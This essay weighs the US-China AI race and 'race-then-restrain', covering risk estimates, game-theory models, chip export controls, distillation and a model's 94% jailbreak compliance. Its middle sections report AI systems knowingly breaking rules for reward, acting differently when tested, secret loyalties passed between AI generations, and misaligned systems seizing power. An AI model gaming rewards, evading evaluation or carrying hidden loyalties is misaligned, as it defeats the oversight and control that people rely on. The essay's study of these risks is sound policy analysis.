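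In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a 15% probability of catastrophe in their game-theory model and explain the figure in a footnote. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51.4% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. Earlier surveys put the combined chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. The 15% falls within the range of these figures but does not come directly from any survey. They call it an evidence-based estimate but warn that the underlying studies face significant uncertainty. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed.

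Even if that number were perfectly accurate, it would not be enough, because the worked comparison needs a separate risk of losing control for each course of action. The surveys give only one figure for the future as a whole. The argument for race-then-restrain depends on the difference in risk between racing without slowing (40% in the example) and racing and then slowing down (15%), which the surveys don't measure.

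Critics of the race think the risk of losing control is high but rarely give a number. In *The Hopium Wars*, his essay against the entente strategy, Tegmark considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone will find a way to control AGI in time if companies simply keep scaling quickly. He bases this on his knowledge of the field, where his MIT research group has worked since 2017. His judgement would justify a high estimate of the risk from racing without slowing, but it gives little basis for estimating how much a later slowdown would help.

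The probability of authoritarian dominance is even harder to estimate. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives reasons for concern but no percentage. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI may free them from that need. The paper cites Chinese security agencies' existing use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang, and the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These examples are good evidence that the Chinese government would use better AI for repression and war, but much weaker evidence that China could dominate other countries.

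One commenter on Tegmark's essay put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25%, and suspected that Amodei would put the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75% if nobody intervened. The second range is only a guess at Amodei's view, but it shows why two people who are equally worried about AI can disagree about racing if one of them thinks authoritarianism is the default outcome.

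Some critics doubt that China is trying to win such a race. Rendall and colleagues find this "far from clear", partly because they don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Anthropic, by contrast, points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A government or company could spend such sums for ordinary economic reasons, so the spending doesn't settle whether China is trying to win the race.

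Rendall and colleagues add that China may start racing if it comes to believe the United States already is. In that case, the 20% risk of dominance under restraint now would depend partly on what Washington does, and racing to escape that risk could increase it.

### How much worse is losing control?

The physicist Arthur Compton faced a similar choice during the Second World War, when scientists discussed whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". People who agree with him should weigh loss of control heavily. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also suggest in *Against racing to AGI* that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, although they leave this out of their calculations.

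The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses the opposite view. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who worry that such reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

An official can reach that conclusion without preferring extinction. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a hypothetical American government that cares only about its own survival, so it considers human extinction and complete defeat by China equally bad. It believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it and either lose control or gain a decisive advantage. The government therefore builds it, because that is the lower risk. If the government considered loss of control three times as bad as defeat, and China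 were certain to keep control, it would hold back, because the 10% risk would count as 30 against 20 for defeat.

Extinction is permanent, which is one reason to give it more weight than authoritarian rule. But authoritarian rule might also be permanent if AI systems could keep a government in power indefinitely, which is a reasonable argument for weighting the two equally. The argument is weaker if China gains only a temporary advantage, from which other countries could recover.

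Roussel and colleagues use a similar weight in their model, in which a frontrunner and a laggard each choose whether to race or pause. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and let the loss from uncontrolled superintelligence be larger, since a state may lose more through extinction than it could gain by winning. Both states do best by pausing if that loss is large enough, but both race if it is small and they are nearly level. This supports Amodei's view that a close race makes caution especially difficult. But in some cases with a wider gap, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard keeps racing, hoping to overtake it. A lead can therefore make the leader willing to slow down without making the rival more willing.

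### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the beliefs that make a race seem worth winning, and ask what else follows from them. The first belief is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

They argue that the advantage would be decisive only if AI produced a very rapid leap in military power. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up with their own projects or stop the leader before it was too late. Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would not have to accept the winner's terms.

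Three dangers follow, and a state has to get past all of them to win. A rational rival that saw such an advantage coming would have reason to consider a preventive attack, one made to stop the leader from gaining it. If the leader avoided war, it might lose control of the system. If it kept control, the few people in charge might use the system to take over their own country.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they give two reasons why a decisive advantage would make it more dangerous. First, a system that could defeat the world's strongest militaries could also overwhelm the state that built it. Second, a leap large enough to leave every rival behind would give researchers very little time, and methods that controlled one generation of AI might fail on a much more capable one. Competition would add pressure to move money and people from control research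 to capabilities.

The percentages in the worked comparison therefore can't move independently. A supporter's belief that the first superintelligence will decide everything raises the estimated danger of a Chinese victory, but it also raises the estimated risk of losing control during the race, and perhaps the risk that remains after a late slowdown.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to hold back as long as the other does. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state can expect to do better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

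Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. To reflect the risks of a race, they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, but racing remains each side's best choice, because 4 is still more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The numbers in both papers only illustrate how each side ranks the outcomes. The important disagreement is about how well a state does if it races alone and wins. It does very well in the prisoner's dilemma but badly in the trust dilemma, where winning doesn't protect it from its own AI.

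A defender of race-then-restrain can reply that the leader would use its lead to make winning safer. But that requires progress slow enough for the leader to recognise the danger point and stop, and slower progress also makes a small lead less decisive. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, an AI at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. If the same is true of China, a Chinese lead of a few months would not let it dominate the democracies, and 20% is too high an estimate of the risk of dominance under restraint now. At 10%, as the worked comparison showed, race-then-restrain can't be the better option if loss of control and authoritarian dominance are weighted equally.

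A supporter could reply that progress may be slow enough to interrupt and still fast enough for a lead of a year or two to be decisive. Katzke and Futerman think a leader that pulls away gradually is less likely to gain a decisive advantage, because the losing states would see it coming and could intervene. The supporter could also make a smaller claim. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds and combines software vulnerabilities by itself. That would be a serious danger even if it fell far short of domination, but it would justify accepting only a much smaller risk of losing control.

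### Uncontrollable at home, obedient in China

The trap argument tests whether racing makes sense under the assumptions used to justify it. Bauschard accuses Amodei of making inconsistent assumptions about American and Chinese AI, and of imagining "a technological revolution without a corresponding political revolution".

Amodei is more careful than that in the passage Bauschard quotes. He writes that Chinese projects will run alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing", and that even if the Chinese projects avoid those risks, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily. He can consistently fear both possible futures, one in which a Chinese developer loses control of its AI and one in which it keeps control and the government uses the AI against other countries.

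But the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. If there is a 60% chance that a Chinese superintelligence would escape control, there can be at most a 40% chance that the Chinese government would use it to dominate anyone. Someone who becomes more worried about alignment should therefore worry less about obedient Chinese weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly say that learning that an AI takeover was unrealistic might increase the probability of catastrophic misuse by people.

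The same reasoning applies to American developers. If they are as likely as Chinese developers to lose control of their AI, that risk is no reason to prefer that they win the race. The case for an American lead would then depend entirely on what each government would do with AI that obeyed it. Amodei avoids this problem in his sentence by claiming that American companies are more careful, a claim that can be tested.

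### Comparing Chinese and American laboratories

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, has collected evidence that they are less careful. It reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. In April 2026, an independent assessment of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found that the model failed to refuse requests about CBRN weapons far more often than American frontier models did.

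Chinese laboratories also often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter to remove the developer's safeguards. Anthropic adds, however, that these laboratories seem to be moving away from this practice and keeping their best models to themselves.

The gap between 94% and 8% is large, and a government body measured it, but it is evidence about misuse. A model that helps a criminal build a weapon is doing what its user asked, whereas loss of control means that a system acts against human intentions. A laboratory could be bad at preventing misuse but no worse than its rivals at preventing loss of control. The publication figures are more relevant to loss of control, since a laboratory that tests little is less likely to notice that it is losing control, though a laboratory may run tests without publishing them.

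American laboratories have had serious failures of their own, including the attack on Hugging Face and the milder incidents at Anthropic. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of the attack as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward. They also note that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so good test results are less reassuring.

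These incidents make it hard to claim that American companies are already preventing such risks. They don't show that American laboratories are more dangerous. Those laboratories have more capable models, so they may encounter such problems first, and a company that publishes more also reveals more of its failures.

The evidence supports a difference in disclosure and in protection against misuse, but it shows much less about which country's systems are more likely to escape control. Better evidence on control would be valuable because it could change the result of the worked comparison. Suppose Chinese laboratories are so careless that restraint carries a 20% risk of losing control instead of 10%. With equal weights, restraint's total rises to 40, and the switch probability has to exceed only 20% instead of 60%.

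### Power in the winner's hands

Even if laboratories were careful and AI obedient, it would still matter whom the AI obeys. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system powerful enough to defeat other countries would also give its controllers a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. They name a company, a project leader and part of the national security establishment as possible controllers.

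Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how this could happen, even in an established democracy. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and they can refuse to cooperate. AI that could replace them would weaken that limit on power. Forethought, a research organisation, describes three ways in which such AI could make a coup easier:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers or officials with AI systems that put the leader's orders first.
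- **Secret loyalty.** A company executive could order AI systems to build hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would do the same for its successors, until such systems were running part of the military.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a takeover.

None of these requires a failure of alignment. If researchers made AI reliably obedient, it could obey someone who wanted to seize power. Time that the leader in the race spends on alignment therefore doesn't remove this danger, and it could even make the systems more useful for a coup.

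Forethought considers the risk significantly higher when a single project leads the field, and warns that a coup in the country at the frontier could eventually let its leaders control the rest of the world. This is a problem for the decisive-lead version of race-then-restrain. Aschenbrenner expected a government project, while Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is needed to reduce other risks. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives a fictional example of how fear could lead a government to centralise anyway. An American company automates AI research in 2029, Chinese competitors follow within months, and the US government responds by merging all American AI development into one project.

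Amodei's September 2026 plan is less exposed, because it keeps several companies at the frontier and puts outside evaluators inside each one. They could check for secret loyalties if they had enough access. Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It believes such measures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts now. A race makes them harder to carry out, because they take time and openness, and a country trying to stay ahead has reason to move fast and keep secrets.

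Power could also concentrate without a coup. In an interview Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Forethought's Rose Hadshar warned that more gradual changes could leave a small elite in effective control of political and economic decisions.

A few American companies hold the democracies' lead in AI models, though supporters of race-then-restrain usually say that "the democracies" should lead. According to Anthropic, China is the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories pursuing the frontier. Anthropic also credits companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, as well as the United States, with creating the technology behind the most advanced chips. Dutch and Japanese voters therefore help to sustain the lead through their countries' industries, but they have no vote on how the companies or the American president use it.

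American voters may not have much control either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* argues that no predictable balance exists between AI companies and the American state, and cites the falling-out between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026. Control of the technology may go to unelected executives if the companies win such disputes, or to whoever holds the presidency if the government wins.

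*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, in Current Affairs, objects to judging countries by whether they are authoritarian. The term describes how a government treats its own people, and the article argues that other countries should care more about whether it is aggressive abroad. On that measure, it considers the United States more dangerous than China, citing American invasions and the overthrow of foreign governments. The distinction is useful, but past conduct is an uncertain guide to what either government would do with a much larger advantage. Voters and courts can also restrain an American president in ways that have no equivalent in China. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable to Chinese or Russian dominance, provided that the United States remains a liberal democracy. A decisive lead makes it less certain that the country will remain one.

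The worked comparison can include this danger too. Suppose, again for illustration, that someone inside the leading country has a 10% chance of seizing power if it races, whether or not it later slows down, and a 5% chance under restraint now. With equal weights, race-then-restrain has an expected total of 55 − 25p, against 35 for restraint now, so the threshold for p rises from 60% to 80%.

Adding the risks together may still understate the problem. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that people attempting such a coup would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves, so a coup in the winning democracy would also increase the risk of losing control.

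## How large the lead is and how it is kept

The leader can slow down in time only if it has a lead it can give up, and the plans of 2024 and early 2025 called for about two years. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. The estimates vary partly because people measure different things and partly because both sides kept releasing models.

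### What a lead in models measures

The published figures measure how long China took to match earlier American models, because nobody can know how long it will need to match today's best one until it has done so.

The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to the research institute Epoch AI, and the gap has ranged from four months to 14. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, into a single score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and counts back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as a tie. The gap reached 14 months because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024. Epoch's data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet surpassed OpenAI's o3, released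 that April.

A figure like this barely moves on the day an American company makes a big leap, but it grows over the following months if no Chinese company matches it. Epoch also dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese labs seem to rush theirs out, so its author adds about two months to the lead as a personal estimate.

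Gaps in scores can give a very different impression from gaps in months. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 points and ByteDance's best model scored 1,464. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reports the index's finding as near parity. But the percentage means little, because the rating scale has no natural zero. Under the standard rating formula, a 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Two chatbots can be almost equally popular and still differ a lot on long, difficult tasks.

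Rankings also go out of date within weeks. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third in the world in July 2026, shortly after its release. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, but the Council on Foreign Relations reports that a joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

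Researchers disagree on whether the gap is growing. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that this gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they measure the gap between the US and China only while China's best models are open-weight.

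David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, thinks the American lead has grown. He put it at three to six months in 2025 in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, and at six to nine months in June 2026 in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that new restrictions might widen the gap to nine months. At the time, the best American model scored 65 on the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47. The nine-month figure is a forecast, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that counted slightly against Chinese models.

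### Why a lead in models need not be a lead in power

According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting that adopting AI widely and building it into physical systems will matter more. China already files more patents, publishes more papers and installs more industrial robots, according to Rogelberg. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Fox Business that global adoption is "the far more relevant figure".

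Anthropic agrees with the principle but not with the order of importance. It calls model intelligence the most important front of the competition, but warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and security services. The Chinese military also may not need to build its models from scratch. The Jamestown Foundation found that researchers tied to the Chinese military and defence industry have published work on distilling reasoning abilities from leading models, some of it on how to avoid detection.

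Counting every resource as a lead in AI also exaggerates China's position. Qian examines several such claims in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Chinese labs are short of chips, not power. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to slow down comfortably, and nobody had a clear answer.

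### What the lead would be without copying

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has tried to explain a gap of about seven months. In its estimate, which ChinaTalk describes, the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch measured.

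That match is encouraging, but it doesn't prove much, because a larger effect of compute and a larger effect of distillation could leave the same difference. IFP also had little evidence on distillation. It relied partly on experiments by DeepSeek. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes one such experiment, in which a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. That shows how much a weak model can learn from a strong one, but a Chinese lab near the frontier has less left to learn.

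IFP's numbers imply a simple rule. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling of the compute ratio adds the same amount of time, it adds 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. With r as the ratio of American to Chinese compute, the lead without distillation is:

3.25 × log₂(r) months

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* equates distillation's 6.5 months with two doublings of compute, or four times as many chips. This conversion is a rough extrapolation, but it shows why chip controls work slowly. Even if Washington halved China's compute tomorrow, the lead would grow by only about three months.

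The ratio depends on whether people count the compute a country makes or the compute it holds. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, which Just Security cites, put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% and China's at 14%, or roughly five to one. China holds far more compute than it can make because it gets so much from abroad.

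### How chip controls work and how they leak

The controls act at three points. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that make the most advanced chips, and since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, which American rules have kept from China since December 2024. The United States also bans sales to China of its own most advanced AI chips.

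RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China can still produce strong models under these rules because controls affect a whole industry more than a single training run. A company can often find enough chips to train one impressive model, but it needs many more to run experiments and serve millions of users. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, fits this pattern. It was capable and cheap, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the company was too short of compute for its low prices to matter much.

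80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies get these chips in several ways, some of them legal. In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, although the Chinese government, wanting to shield domestic chipmakers, asked AI developers not to buy it yet. Companies in China then bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are normally used for games and design and fall just below the legal limits.

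Smugglers also bring AI chips into China. One group replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of a made-up brand, and its network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of them. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic. Enforcement can help. Malaysia began to require export permits after the United States threatened to restrict shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

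Renting chips abroad is the largest gap in the export controls. The law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Chinese companies could rent chips in Malaysia that they couldn't buy at home. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew there with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending that much training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

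### American policy at the end of 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. According to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

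The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, so a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power at many unconnected sites. That would be awkward for training one large model but adequate for many experiments. Early signs suggest that the restrictions still hurt. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity.

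Congress is considering further steps. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill extending export controls to remote access. The three bills that Amodei supports were still proposals in mid-November:

- AI Overwatch would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China.
- Chip Security would have the Commerce Department track chips, so that it could notice when they go somewhere they shouldn't.
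- MATCH would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to apply the same limits as the United States on equipment for Chinese chipmakers.

The executive branch also has to want to enforce such laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. An administration that wants good trade relations with China has a reason to tolerate some diversion.

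### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics think the controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, so that the United States will delay China by a few years now but lose its leverage later. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive at the time, argued for selling China more chips so that its developers would keep using American technology. Nvidia would have profited from this, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. DeepSeek is in fact moving its software onto Huawei's Ascend chips.

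Anthropic replies that Beijing was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips. The Made in China 2025 plan and China's state chip fund began years before the controls. Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H200 even when Washington allowed them, which supports Anthropic's reply. If China wants self-sufficiency whether or not it can buy American chips, selling it more of them won't remove the motive.

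For now, production figures also support the case for the controls. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output may still be growing, but Nvidia's is growing faster. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip can do two quadrillion low-precision operations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 35 to 50 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei also depends on foreign parts. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of its AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory, and the rest rely on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

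China could still have a strong chip industry in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project expects SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to need many years to catch up fully, because only ASML has built the most advanced chipmaking machines. It also forecasts that the decisive period for AI will come in 2027 and 2028, when SMIC will still be behind. People who expect that period to come soon can accept some extra Chinese investment in exchange for a lead now. If it comes ten years later, the critics' argument becomes much stronger.

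### Distillation and drafting

Chips explain only part of how China keeps up. Another part is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a rival's. The developer opens many accounts, or buys access through a reseller, and sends prompts that cover the skills it wants. It then trains its model on the answers, and on the rival model's reasoning if that is visible. CNAS (2026) points out that many companies use distillation legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies object when a competitor distils their models without permission.

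Distillation saves compute because it replaces trial and error. According to Hindustan Times, American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from what works. A Chinese developer can instead train on the solutions those models produce.

In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions. By September, Anthropic was reporting over 180 million messages to five companies in five months. These numbers show how hard Chinese companies are trying, but not how much they gain. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan called the distillation campaigns serious but said they don't fully explain China's progress, since distillation can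 improve a model only so far and Chinese labs have made real innovations of their own. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the benefits are very uneven, with large gains in some skills, especially where a lab doesn't yet have a full training process. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions.

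ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says he reportedly did so partly to avoid angering the White House, and partly because copying Claude could help ByteDance close the gap but would make it hard to move ahead. So a China that depends on distillation can stay close to the United States without being about to overtake it.

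Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to detect attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. At OpenAI, testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both figures come from the companies, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some also sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary.

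Hiding the reasoning helps least in programming. The customer has to see which files the model edits and which commands it runs. A Chinese lab can train on those actions and test the code. This is a serious weakness, because AI research is mostly software work. MiniMax, whose campaign focused on programming by AI agents, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million interactions in Anthropic's earlier report.

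Distillation is one form of what ChinaTalk calls drafting, after the cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader. A lab that stays a few months behind can buy older training data and practice tasks at a fraction of the original price, read about methods that already work and avoid paying for failed experiments. Good defences against distillation leave most of these savings in place. ChinaTalk therefore suggests that China probably gains somewhat more than 6.5 months from drafting, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't draft at all.

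Epoch AI doubts that drafting can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would move further ahead in that time.

### Stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Someone who stole a copy could use the model without training it or spending months imitating it, as long as they had enough chips to run it. The other leaks shorten a lead gradually, but a theft could end the lead in that model's capabilities at once.

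ChinaTalk lists theft as one form of drafting but doesn't quantify it, and estimates based on past models can't account for a single future theft. Theft could also reduce the extra lead that companies gain by keeping models in-house. An unreleased model is safe from ordinary distillation because outsiders can't send it prompts, but the further ahead it is, the more a spy would gain by stealing it. Aschenbrenner put security at the centre of his plan for this reason. A country that had held its lead for two years could lose most of it through one security failure.

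### Is a lead of 12 to 24 months possible?

Anthropic claims that policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. By IFP's numbers, the lead would be about 13 months, just inside that range, if distillation stopped completely and the United States still had 16 times China's compute. If distillation continued at its present level, the lead would reach 12 months only if China's compute fell to about a fiftieth of America's. That is roughly the ratio between what the two countries make for themselves, so Washington would have to close nearly every route by which China gets American chips, including the ones it now allows.

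Doing both would give a lead of about 18 months. Under the rule, a 24-month lead would require a compute ratio of about 170 to 1 with no distillation. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under the same rule, that would give a lead of only about 11 months, although the estimate counts compute differently from IFP's.

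Anthropic could answer that the rule describes the past. More compute lets a lab run more experiments and find better methods, and if AI systems take over AI research, the side with more compute could pull away faster. That would make a 24-month lead more plausible, but the lead would depend on recursive self-improvement, the process that Amodei wants to slow down.

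## Turning a lead into time for safety work

In 2025, Amodei gave an example of a prudent amount of time to spend on safety, in which the United States uses six months of a two-year lead and keeps 18 months in reserve. His essay of September 2026 instead gives a rule for the most time that anyone could spend. In a passage Qian quotes, he writes that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" of American companies over authoritarian regimes.

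If the lead is about seven months, using a quarter of it for safety work gives less than two months. Using all of it gives seven, with no margin if the work takes longer than planned. Whether seven months is the maximum depends on what happens to China's speed while the leader slows down. How careful a leader can be with a rival close behind also matters, and researchers have modelled this since 2013.

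### How much caution a lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

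A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose all the teams know how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader chooses safety level s. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its AI would then succeed with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to cut its safety and compete as long as:

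s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, its advantage divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If its advantage is 0.25 and enmity is 1, its safety level is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. With the same advantage, the chance of disaster is 50% at an enmity of 0.5 and zero at 0.25.

This supports Amodei's claim that neither side can be careful when the two are tied, because a lead of zero gives a safety level of zero. But enmity matters as much as the lead, so a country that doubles its lead in a way that also doubles enmity, for example from 0.4 to 0.8, can be no more cautious than before. The enmity in this calculation is the follower's, meaning how much China would mind an American victory. Export controls widen the lead, but they may also convince Chinese leaders that losing would be intolerable.

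Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that vary over a range twice as wide as the safety scale, the chance of disaster by their formulas is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if both know everything. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions, and a leader that discovers it is far ahead can't make up for this, because safety can't go above 1. However, when enmity is low and capability counts for little, open information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

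This result is a weak argument against Amodei's plan, even though evaluators inside every company might reveal how close the competition is. In a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, while a firm that slows down over time has to know whether the other firm is slowing down too. Race-then-restrain is closer to the second situation.

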